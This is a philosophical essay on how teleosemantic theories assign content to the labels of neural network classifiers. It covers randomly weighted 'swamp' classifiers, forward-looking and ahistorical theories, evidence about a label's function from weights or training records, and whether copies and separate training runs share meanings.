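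The random cow classifier wouldn't acquire functions in this way just by sorting photographs. Its weights stay the same whatever it answers, so it learns nothing, and Shea's condition about survival applies only to organisms. If the company resumed training, the random classifier could start to acquire functions. Neander's worry would not arise, because the training program has a history even though the weights don't. But the classifier is already accurate, so training would hardly change it. After the first few steps, chance would still explain almost everything about its weights. Since Shea allows stabilisation to come in degrees, he could say the function is marginal at first.

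Lalor thinks that content can arise even faster, within a single act. Suppose Swampman raises his hand to shoo away a fly. He stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. By then, Lalor says, the states that control his movements are about the fly. They would not be about anything if he were moved from planet to planet too quickly to complete one act of perception. This account is hard to apply to the cow classifier, because a photograph passes through the network only once and nothing corrects the calculation on the way. A camera that used the network to keep turning towards a moving cow would be more like Swampman following the fly.

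Lalor also describes a process that moves Swampman from planet to planet until he reaches one that suits his eyes, lungs and speech, then leaves him there. He is on that planet because it suits him. A company could similarly try a random network on cows, tumours and bad debts, then use it for whichever task it happened to do well. The network's placement in that job would then have a history, even though its weights would not.

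### Is it enough to look optimised?

Abram Demski, who writes about AI alignment, holds that a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect. He distinguishes a historical sense of "optimised", in which the optimisation happened in the past, from a sense in which a thing counts as optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman is optimised in the second sense, because we can predict a great deal about his body by assuming that its parts serve the usual biological purposes. The random duplicate is too, because we can predict most of its outputs by assuming that it is there to detect cows.

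Demski doesn't firmly choose between the two versions, and admits that the second has a drawback. Somewhere in the universe, particles of gas may briefly spell out "1+1=2", and on this version the pattern would mean that one plus one is two. Demski points out that chance isn't the better hypothesis about that patch of gas at that moment, even if it is the better one about gases in general.

The main objection is that this version gives up the history that made the theory distinctive. Demski concedes that it may no longer count as teleosemantics, but still thinks it keeps the important insight. Giving up history has a further cost for classifiers, because history was what kept mistakes out of a state's content. One can measure how well a hypothesis predicts a network by counting the bits needed to list the network's outputs once the hypothesis is known. If the outputs agree with the hypothesis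 in a share a of n photographs, the list takes about

n × [−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)] bits.

Suppose there are 2,000 photographs and the "cow" state occurs for half of them:

| Hypothesis about when the state occurs | Agreement with the outputs | Bits needed for the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 |
| When there is pasture | 90% | 938 |
| When there is a cow | 95% | 573 |
| When there is a cow or a horse at dusk | 97% | 389 |

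Cows predict the outputs better than pasture does. But adding "or a horse at dusk" saves another 184 bits and takes only about 144 bits to write in plain text, so the either-or hypothesis does better overall and the disjunction problem returns. A defender could answer that anyone who expects an imperfect cow detector already expects it to confuse cows with similar animals, so those mistakes are less surprising. That is plausible for horses at dusk, but not for pictures that look like pure noise.

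### Random weights in real networks

Papineau's reply depends on swamp creatures not existing, so it matters whether swamp classifiers exist. An engineer can make a classifier without training it, for example by setting a logistic unit's weight to 4 by hand, so that it outputs 0.98 for a photograph showing a patch of hide. The unit still gets a function from its maker's intention, as a new kind of can opener does. Shea also counts design as a source of functions. His example is a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, a result that learning from feedback would never stabilise. But these functions depend on a designer's mind, so they can't explain how anything came to have content in the first place.

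Accurate networks made of random weights look more like Swampman. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) describe how to find them in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They gave a large network random weights and never changed them. A program instead gave each connection a score, kept the connections with the highest scores in each layer, and switched off the rest. Training changed only the scores, by the rule

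new score = old score − learning rate × g × weight × signal,

where g is the rate at which the loss changes with the total input to the unit that receives the connection, and the signal is the activity that arrives along it.

For example, suppose a logistic unit can use only one of two connections, both carrying a signal of 1. The first has a fixed weight of −1 and a score of 0.50, and the second has a fixed weight of 1 and a score of 0.45. The unit uses the connection with the higher score, so its output for a photograph with the target "cow" is 0.27, and g is 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores become 0.43 and 0.52. The unit now uses the second connection, so its output rises to 0.73 and the loss drops from 1.31 to 0.31.

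Ramanujan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet. They used a large network called Wide ResNet-50 and kept 30% of its connections:

| Network | Weights in use | Weights trained? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | yes | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, a smaller design | 21.8 million | yes | 73.3% |
| Part of a random Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | no | 73.3% |

In the random network, every weight in a layer had the same size and only its sign was random. When the sizes were random too, accuracy was about 68%.

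The accurate part was in some sense there before the search began. Let q be the probability that a given part of a random network is accurate enough, and S the number of possible parts. If we treat the parts as independent, the probability that none is accurate enough is (1 − q)^S. Even if q is one in a billion, with ten billion parts that probability is about 0.00005. Large networks have far more parts than that, since there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 connections from even 100.

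But before the search, nothing distinguished the accurate part of the network from the rest. In smaller experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues found that a random network with nearly all its connections switched on gives random answers. Specifying which 30% of 69 million connections to keep can take about 61 million bits (nearly 8 megabytes), and the search supplied that information by using the training targets. The final network therefore has a history, even though its weights never changed.

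This history resembles ordinary selection more closely than gradient descent on weights does. The rival connections actually exist, and the program keeps some and rejects others because of how they affect the loss. This fits well with Garson and Papineau's account, on which a connection gets its function by persisting better than its rivals. However, the program also raises the scores of switched-off connections by calculating what they would contribute. So a connection can enter the network because of an effect it has not yet had, although it will stay only if its calculated effect continues to be useful.

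*Slot Machines* (2021) describes another search of this kind. Each connection has a few fixed random weights, and training selects which one it uses. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network with two options per connection got 97.0% of the test images right, and one with eight options got 98.2%.

Even the duplicate of the single-weight unit would usually have a history. A program might produce it by making random units until one matches a trained unit, then keeping that one. Had the trained weight been different, the program would have kept a different unit, so by Millikan's standard this looks like copying. Demski tentatively suggests that something similar is true of Swampman, since the person telling the story chose him from all the things that lightning might have made. To get a real swamp classifier, somebody would have to install a random network without first checking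 what it does, and unless the network were tiny, it would almost certainly be useless.

### Can the future replace the past?

Some philosophers would rather change the theory than deny that Swampman has thoughts. Cameron Buckner changed it for another reason, to explain how animals can be wrong without appealing to an ideal period of past learning. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) proposes that a representation's content depends on how further learning would change it. In a given environment, it represents whatever property it would most likely come to indicate better if properly functioning error correction revised it.

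Buckner's three-year-old daughter, seeing a tiger at the zoo for the first time, called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so it is hard to find a time when her representation responded only to cats. But she would very probably learn the difference with further experience, so on Buckner's theory the representation already meant *cat* and she was mistaken about the tiger.

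This doesn't require the future to affect the present. Suppose someone mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck and expects it to quack. When it doesn't, the mismatch between the prediction and what they hear is enough to start a revision, without any information about where the revisions will end.

Buckner supports the theory with an experiment on ravens, which hide food and guard it from other ravens that can see them. Buckner and two colleagues first taught ravens to use a peephole to find out where a person was hiding food. Later the ravens hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven next door. They guarded it when the peephole was open, although they could see no other raven. Buckner concludes that they represented being seen and not just the direction of another bird's gaze. They had learned that an open peephole was another sign of being seen, as one would expect if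 their representation was developing into an indicator of it.

Shea argues that if functions came from future benefits, there would be far too many of them, because almost any output would be beneficial in some possible future. Shea also argues that a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. Buckner's theory partly avoids both problems by relying on an existing learning process and its most likely course in a particular environment. But that course can change with the environment. On a farm where the difference between cows and horses doesn't matter, learning might merge the two categories, and the state would then mean something like "large animal".

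On this theory, an accidental duplicate of the child would represent cats as soon as it appeared, provided that its ability to learn counted as functioning properly. But the theory denies this kind of content to both the trained cow classifier and its random duplicate. Buckner sets supervised training aside because whoever supplies the targets does what the theory is supposed to explain. A classifier that has stopped learning is also like a frog that will snap at pellets forever, and Buckner says that such a frog lacks this kind of content, though it may have simpler kinds.

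### Hundertmark's dilemma

Other theories that don't appeal to history rely on what a system is disposed to do now. Timothy Schroeder says that a state represents something if a mechanism regulates the state so that it corresponds to that thing, much as the body regulates its temperature. Bence Nanay's theory concerns representations that guide actions, such as the representation of a cup's position that guides a hand. He says that such a state represents something if carrying information about that thing would help the organism's fitness.

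Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that theories like these face a choice between two bad options. One is to let a system's actual circumstances determine its dispositions. A blindfolded person's visual system is then no longer disposed to correct itself, so on Schroeder's theory the person's visual images would have no content. No behaviour could improve the fitness of an animal with no mates left, so on Nanay's theory the animal would have no representations to guide its actions.

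The alternative is to count only standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water if the film weren't there. Likewise, the blindfolded person's visual system would correct itself in a healthy body with a clear view. But Hundertmark thinks these conditions are most plausibly standard because selection shaped the system to work in them, and that explanation depends on history again.

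The dilemma arises for any theory that relies on the dispositions of particular representations, or of the systems that produce or use them, if the environment affects how those dispositions manifest. Hundertmark suggests that the best way out may be to rely instead on what things of a certain type are disposed to do, but then one has to explain what makes two things members of the same type. Another option is to look for standard conditions that don't depend on history.

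Suppose the "cow" state means that there is a cow because the network is disposed to enter that state when a cow is in front of the camera. With the lens cap on, the network won't respond to cows. Either the state loses its content until the cap comes off, or the disposition only has to hold under standard conditions, which include having the cap off. To justify counting that condition as standard for the trained classifier, we can appeal to the photographs that shaped its weights, which were all taken with the cap off, but the random duplicate has no such photographs in its past.

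For a frozen classifier, one whose weights no longer change, a theory could avoid the dilemma in a way that isn't available for a living brain. It could ignore cameras and cows and consider only which arrays of pixel values produce the state. On a working computer, the weights alone determine which arrays do. But the state could then never be false, as on a simple causal theory.

Hundertmark doesn't discuss Buckner, but the dilemma seems to apply to the forward-looking theory too, because the revisions a network is likely to make depend on its surroundings, and its learning has to function properly. Freezing a network raises the problem in a new form, since the company could switch training back on at any time, perhaps with a method that trains the network on its own predictions. It is unclear whether a frozen network is still disposed to revise its states or whether freezing has removed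 the disposition. Hundertmark's examples illustrate both possibilities: sugar wrapped in cling film is still soluble, but a knight in armour is no longer vulnerable.

The weights alone don't determine which of these descriptions is correct. It seems right to say that the company's networks can still learn if it freezes them only between monthly rounds of training, and that they can't if it sells them as finished products. The answer depends on what the company made them for. Nobody made the random duplicate for anything, so there is no answer of this kind for it until someone gives it a deployment function by putting it to use.

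## How can a label's function be found when training records are missing?

Suppose the company behind the cow classifier goes bankrupt and somebody wipes its disks, destroying the photographs, targets and checkpoints. Only the final weights survive, on a farm computer. On Millikan's view, the "cow" state keeps its function because the training still happened. People have only lost a way of finding out what that function is. A classifier that came together by chance, like Swampman, would have no function to find. But an accurate network with a million weights almost certainly didn't arise by chance, so even an unmarked file of weights is good evidence of some training history.

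Biologists face a similar problem with extinct animals. The dinosaur *Parasaurolophus* had a long, hollow crest. The crest has no opening at the tip, which counts against an old suggestion that it was a snorkel. The tubes inside could have amplified the animal's calls. But to conclude that this was the crest's function, biologists have to assume that louder calls helped the animal's ancestors and so helped the crest to spread. They at least know that natural selection favours survival and reproduction. Engineers can train a network for almost any purpose, so anyone trying to find a label's function has more possible histories to rule out.

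### Full data and checkpoints

Some developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) released the whole dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) on which it trained its Olmo 3 language models. Willison (2025) notes in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that the checkpoints and the training process are public too.

With such records one can trace an output back to training examples. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that this usually takes too much computing. Influence functions estimate the result instead. The influence of a training example z on the network's output for a new example z′ is

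g(z′) · H⁻¹ · g(z),

where g is the gradient of the loss on an example and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The simplest version leaves out H and measures only whether the two examples push the weights in the same direction.

A logistic unit with a weight of 1.8 for a cow's shape and 0.4 for grass gives an empty pasture a probability of 0.60 for "cow". To trace this answer, we treat "cow" as the target, which makes the gradient (0.60 − 1) × (0, 1) = (0, −0.40). A training photograph of a cow on pasture has an output of 0.90 and a gradient of (−0.10, −0.10), so its influence, the dot product of the two gradients, is 0.04. A photograph of a cow on a beach has no influence because it contains no grass. An empty pasture with the target "no cow" has an influence of −0.24. The photographs of cows on pasture therefore raised the probability of "cow" for the empty pasture, and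 those of empty pastures lowered it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores find the right examples. They trained small language models in pairs, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair received all the text, and the other received the same text without sentences that had a certain property. For example, they removed sentences with words like "anymore" that normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Removing them reduced how often the largest model preferred the correct sentence, from 86 to 54 of 100 test pairs.

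The researchers then took the test items that only the model trained on all the text got right, and looked at the ten training sentences that most influenced each one. With the best of three versions of the formula, up to 86% of these sentences had the relevant property when the test concerned phrases like "there are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for words like "anymore", 30% for words like "himself", and 35% for facts such as which city is a country's capital.

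Many of the other sentences were less directly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". When the test concerned a fact, most of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may have affected the details. The scores still seem to be a useful guide, though they often point to something other than the expected examples.

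An influence score also identifies whole examples, not the properties that made them influential. A photograph of a cow on pasture may score highly because of the cow or because of the grass. To find out which, the company could paste the same cows onto roads, keep the targets and retrain the network. If empty pastures no longer trigger the "cow" state, grass in the original photographs caused that mistake. The targets would then show that responding to grass had been useful only when a cow was also present.

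Researchers can use checkpoints to follow a feature through training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the Pythia language models, which have 154 public checkpoints each, up to step 143,000 and mostly 1,000 steps apart. Suppose a hidden feature in the cow classifier responds to horns. At each checkpoint, a researcher can measure how well the feature tracks horns and how much the loss rises when she switches it off. If switching it off already raised the loss at step 5,000, and the feature then grew, its usefulness probably explains the growth. If it grew for a long time without affecting the loss, it is more likely a side effect.

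### Weights and a partial description

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that works through problems step by step, released its weights and those of the base model they trained it from, but not the training data. Comparing the two sets of weights at least shows the direction in which training moved the network.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use this direction to estimate how much of each class the training data contained. They construct a series of networks with weights between the base and final ones. For each network, they measure how strongly sample texts from each class would move it towards the final weights, and a small extra network turns these measurements into estimated shares. They tested the method by training two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on known mixtures from four collections of text. For BERT, the estimated shares were off by about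 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 15 for guessing equal shares for all classes.

The method works only if the researchers know where the data came from and can supply samples already sorted into the right classes. It could show that half of the company's examples were in the "cow" class, but somebody would first have to know what belonged in that class.

In one experiment in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) took a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics and pretended not to know its training data. They used the classifier to label passages from Wikipedia, then chose 1,000 passages whose combined gradient pointed from the base weights towards the final ones. A new classifier trained on these passages got 80% of test stories right, compared with 66% for one trained on random passages and 88% for the original.

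The passages could have much of the real data's effect in training without resembling it. By one measure of the distance between collections of text, they were hardly closer to the news stories than random passages were (1.07 against 1.11). This matters for a proper-function theory because a function depends on what actually shaped the weights, not on what could have shaped them.

The labelling step causes a further difficulty. Applied to the cow classifier, the same method would give a photograph of a horse at dusk the target "cow", because the classifier labels it "cow". In the reconstructed history the classifier would never have made a mistake, and the disjunction problem would return.

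Losing the exact training examples may not matter. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) describes an attacker who reconstructs pictures of cats and dogs from a classifier. They aren't the original pictures, but the attacker still learns what sort of data to expect. Finding a label's function also requires knowing what the targets recorded about the original pictures.

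### Weights alone

Meta's base Llama 3 language models are close to a case where only the weights are available. Anyone can download the weights, but Meta hasn't released the training texts or the random weights from which training began, so outsiders can't calculate the direction of training. They can still experiment on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can change a network's internal activity at any point, as precisely as they like.

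The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

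To test for information, researchers train a probe to identify the property from the activity and check it on new inputs. To test for use, they alter the activity so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. If the system uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the way expected from losing it. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was", which is also singular, its answer has changed for some other reason.

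Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the model's internal activity until probes identify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation is probably right.

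*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that the amount of information can't explain. Someone puts on glasses that flip the image from left to right and reaches for things on the wrong side, though their visual states carry as much information about the objects as before. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its conditions for representation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. That may be reasonable in a test of whether something is a representation, but finding out whether a label is mistaken requires considering misrepresentation.

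Harding's tests require no knowledge of the past, but they do require a task, because performance can only be better or worse at some task. Harding stipulates the task and a measure of how good each output is, and leaves the question of where tasks come from to particular theories of representation. She intends the criteria to suit several theories, including Millikan's. On a proper-function theory, history determines the task, so a researcher who chooses a task for the cow classifier is already assuming something about its history. Harding also allows that when two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can separate them, it may be indeterminate which one the pattern represents.

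### Query access alone

ChatGPT's users can send it questions and read its answers, but they can't examine its weights. If the cow classifier were available only in this way, researchers could still test it with photographs of cows on beaches and of empty pastures. Its answers would show what triggers the "cow" state, but not which hidden features were responsible.

Outputs can also provide evidence about training data. Membership inference means testing whether a particular example was in the data, for instance by checking whether the network's loss on it is unusually low. Huang and colleagues used this to estimate each class's share of the training data. Their estimates were off by about 6 percentage points for BERT but 14 for GPT-2, hardly better than guessing equal shares.

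The network's owner could show an inspector a training log containing the weights at each step and the batch of examples that produced the next update. The inspector could then check the log by repeating some of the steps. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that an owner can forge such a log, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. An update depends only on a batch's average gradient, so the owner can substitute a different batch with nearly the same average. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers whether owners could use such substitutions to deny having trained on someone's data.

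Training data is hard to forge convincingly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, repeated genuine training steps and found that the results varied slightly because of the hardware and software. Existing forgeries produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so a careful inspector would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, for some simple models, the size of the set of data that would pass inspection is proportional to the error the inspector allows.

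### Two histories with the same weights

Thudi and colleagues conclude that having learned from certain data is a matter of how a network reached its weights and not of which weights it reached. A logistic unit shows why this matters for functions. Suppose its one input is 1 when a photograph shows a cow, grass or both, and −1 when it shows neither. One company trains such a unit to find cows, and another trains an identical unit to find pasture. Each uses 1,000 photographs, and the annotators make no mistakes:

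| Photographs | Input | In the cow company's data | In the pasture company's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 1 | 450, target 1 | 450, target 1 |
| Empty pasture | 1 | 50, target 0 | none |
| Cow in a barn | 1 | none | 50, target 0 |
| Car park | −1 | 500, target 0 | 500, target 0 |

Both weights start at 0, so every output is 0.5. The average gradient is the same for both companies:

[450 × (−0.5) + 50 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.5 × (−1)] / 1,000 = −0.45.

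With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes both weights to 0.045. Every later step also changes both weights equally, and they settle at about 2.94. Each unit then gives a probability of 0.95 to any photograph with a cow or grass in it, and 0.05 to a photograph of a car park.

The histories differ in more than what the annotators had in mind. Training repeatedly corrected one unit for responding to empty pastures and the other for responding to cows in barns. If functions come from what training stabilised, or from what the training algorithm was supposed to fit, one unit is supposed to find cows and the other to find pasture. When both respond to a new photograph of an empty pasture, the first is wrong and the second is right. (A theory like Neander's might give both states the content "cow or grass", since neither unit is sensitive to anything more specific.)

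No test on the weights can distinguish these functions, because each unit has only one weight and the two weights are equal. Probes and interventions would also give identical results. A researcher who stipulated that the task was finding cows would count both units' responses to the empty pasture as errors.

A large network would normally learn to distinguish cows from grass, so it would be much harder to find two training histories that led to exactly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues argue that even in large networks, different data can produce arbitrarily similar weights. Suliman and colleagues agree that infinitely many batches may have the same gradient, but suspect that finding one made of valid images and targets may be computationally infeasible. A large network's weights could therefore be strong evidence of how it was trained, even if they can't prove it.

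How strong the evidence is depends on how likely each history was to produce those weights. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a cow history after seeing the weights = odds before × P(weights given a cow history) / P(weights given a pasture history).

For the two units the last fraction is 1, so examining the weight doesn't change the odds. For a large network, tests can change them. Suppose the network applies the label to most cows on beaches but not to most empty pastures. If this result is ten times as likely after training on cows as after training on pasture, even odds become ten to one in favour of cows. But the figure of ten assumes that the training worked and that, for example, the update rule had the right sign.

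Evidence from present behaviour supports a claim about a label's function only together with assumptions about the training. Some of the best evidence for those assumptions may be outside the network, for example in an invoice or the list of class names. Changing the name "cow" would not change the weights, but somebody typed it, and that is a clue to what the annotators recorded. If 95% of networks trained on cows have that name, and only 5% of those trained on pasture do, finding it raises the odds that a network was trained on cows from even to 19 to 1. For the two units, the name would then be better evidence than any experiment on the weights.

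## Do networks with a shared training history share the meanings of their labels?

The cow company's unit and the pasture company's unit had the same weights but different histories. Engineers more often encounter networks with different weights but some shared history. Companies copy networks, repeat the same training, build new networks on old ones, and use one network's answers to train another. Whether the resulting labels share a meaning depends on what passes from one network to the next.

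### Copies

Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo that learns from many photographs of ducks. Somebody emails the program to a computer in Austin. Are the outputs in Austin about ducks too?

On Millikan's theory, a trained network and its copy almost certainly share the meanings of their labels. Suppose a network in Oslo is copied to a computer in Austin. If a weight in the Oslo network had been 3 instead of 2, the same weight in Austin would also have been 3, so the two programs belong to a reproductively established family, a group whose members resemble one another because of copying. If somebody sent the program because it recognised ducks, then recognising ducks is a direct proper function of the copy. Backup software copies every file on a disk, however well it works, so the network's success doesn't explain why a backup copy exists. But the software's job is to produce files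 that do whatever the originals did, so the backup can derive its function from that job.

Shea's account seems to need a small addition. His learning condition concerns what a system has learned, and the computer in Austin hasn't learned anything. The natural addition is that the system is the program, whichever machine it runs on. Without something like it, hardly any classifier in use would have a function from its training, because engineers usually train a network on one computer and install copies on others.

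The outputs of exact copies can still be about different things. Cappelen and Dever describe a program called Lockdown, which classifies going outdoors as safe or unsafe. Albert runs it in Oslo and gets "safe", while Beth runs it in Stockholm and gets "unsafe". The two outputs don't conflict, because each is about the user's location. Copies of the cow classifier work the same way if each copy's "cow" state means that there is a cow in front of its own camera. The copies share a rule that pairs outputs with conditions, as bees share a rule that pairs dances with places.

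### Several runs on the same data

The company trained the five cow classifiers with the same code, photographs and targets, but with different seeds. The networks are not copies of one another, because if one run had gone wrong, the other four would have been no different.

That seems to be enough for a shared function. Two chameleons on the same carpet have skin patterns with the same derived function because the same kind of inherited mechanism produced both patterns in the same surroundings, even though neither pattern is a copy of the other. Similarly, copies of one algorithm produced the five networks by fitting the same data. Shea's account gives the same result, since each training run stabilised agreement with the same targets.

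Networks with the same function can behave very differently, though. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks of one design on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily altered versions from ImageNet-C, a test collection that other researchers had made, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings:

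| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened photographs | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary tests, and they stress that this differs from a flaw in the data. If the data rewarded a bad shortcut, every run should learn the same one, but here each network's weaknesses depended on chance. Crawford and colleagues reported a later example of weaknesses specific to a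 single run in 2026, when they described adversarial bugs, alterations that fool one network but not others with different starting weights.

The 50 networks differ in ways their average scores don't show. Any two of them gave different answers for about 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. Do the labels of such networks have the same meanings, so that the networks differ in their errors, or do the meanings differ?

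Suppose two of the company's networks receive a photograph of a cow on a beach, and only the first goes into its "cow" state. If the state means the same in both, one of them has made a mistake. But if the second relies more on grass, perhaps its state means "cow on grass", in which case both are right and they don't disagree. Reinterpreting states this way would remove every other disagreement between them too, because one can always adjust each network's content to fit its responses, which is the disjunction problem again. It would also invalidate the comparison by D'Amour and colleagues, who could say that one network did worse on pixelated photographs only because they held both to the same standard.

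It therefore seems better to say that the two networks' labels share a content, and most proper-function theories support this, though some might not. On Martínez's recipe, the label could mean "cow" in one run and "grazing livestock farm" in another that also relied on grass. Neander's theory could also assign them different contents if one network were sensitive only to grass. Anyone who accepts these results has to say that a random number chosen before training can change what a label means. On a consumer-based theory, this seed makes no such difference. If either network could run the farmer's camera, and his walks to the gate succeed when there is a cow, both states mean that there is a cow.

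### Comparing the insides of networks

The networks' internal states might show whether their labels share a content, but not through a unit-by-unit comparison. The seventh hidden unit in one network needn't do the same job as the seventh in another, and networks can have different numbers of units. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this problem for Paul Churchland, who held that a state's meaning depends on its position among a network's other possible patterns of activity. If two networks have different units, what could make a position in one the same as a position in the other?

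Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that one can compare the distances between patterns instead of their positions. Suppose one network's patterns for two red samples are a distance of 1 apart, and its pattern for a blue sample is 4 from one red and 5 from the other. In a second network the distances are 2, 8 and 10. The two sets of distances correlate at 1, the highest possible value, although the second network's patterns are twice as far apart and it may have more units.

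They trained small networks to sort measurements of light from 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the measurements in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species, and trained five networks on each encoding from different random weights. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for three of the encodings and somewhat lower for comparisons with the fourth. Some of this similarity was already in the inputs, since two of the three encodings were almost perfectly correlated before training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them.

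Researchers have since made similar comparisons between very large networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because they approach a common model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on.

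Others doubt how much of the similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common measures rise with a network's size even when the two sets of patterns are unrelated. Wide layers produce more chance similarity, and deep networks have more pairs of layers for researchers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared, but networks still tended to place the same inputs close together. This second measure needs much less correction, because if we find a photograph's 10 nearest neighbours among 999 others in each network, the two lists overlap by only 1% on average by chance.

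Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, similarity rose strongly with model size before the correction (0.68) but fell strongly after it (−0.85). They attribute this change to comparing only the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that the studies reach different results partly because they measure different kinds of similarity, and that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

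### Why similarity doesn't settle what a label means

Even perfect convergence between two networks wouldn't establish what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Similarity measures show that two networks organise their inputs alike, but they can't distinguish correct representation from error. If both networks group horses at dusk with cows, this shared mistake makes them more similar.

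The results of D'Amour and colleagues show how common shared mistakes are. Two of their networks agreed on 84% of the ordinary photographs. Both were right on at most 75.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 8%. On ObjectNet they agreed on 49% of the photographs and were right on 26%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. (Some of the recorded targets are probably wrong, which would lower these figures a little.) Someone who used agreement between networks as the test of whether an answer is correct would count all these shared mistakes as correct.

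The cow company's unit and the pasture company's unit are a simpler counterexample. Their responses are identical, so they get the highest score on every measure of similarity, yet one is supposed to find cows and the other pasture. Networks can also share a content without being similar. If a farm replaced its network with one of a completely different design, and the farmer kept using the "cow" state in the same way and for the same reason, the state would still mean that there is a cow.

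Similar responses can be evidence that two networks' labels have the same content, even though the content does not consist in that similarity. If the networks respond alike to thousands of varied photographs, they probably learned from similar targets, which is a reason to expect similar functions.

### One pretrained network with different output layers

Companies often start from a pretrained network, one already trained on a large general collection of pictures or text. They copy its hidden layers, add a new last layer for their own classes, and train the result on their own examples.

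Suppose a farm company and a quarry company copy the same hidden layers, and each adds a new last layer. One hidden feature responds to large brown patches. The copies of this feature form a reproductively established family. People copied it along with thousands of others because the whole set had proved useful for many tasks, so its inherited function is fairly general. The new last layers are its consumers. The farm company's layer uses the feature to recognise cows and the quarry company's uses it to recognise bare earth, so on Millikan's theory the feature can have a different content relative to each.

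The output states, by contrast, are new in both networks, and each gets its function from its own company's targets and users. Although the hidden layers, which contain almost all the weights, have a common origin, this doesn't give the labels a shared meaning. In the farm's network, the first output position may mean that there is a cow, while in the quarry's it may mean that there is bare earth.

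When the companies have the same task, their networks' labels can share a function, as the labels of separate runs do, but the networks still end up with different weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues trained 30 more image classifiers from a single pretrained network, changing only the random choices in the later training. Pairs of these networks disagreed about 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet ones, which is roughly half the rate for networks with separate origins, or less. The common start may explain part of the difference, but these networks were also more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement.

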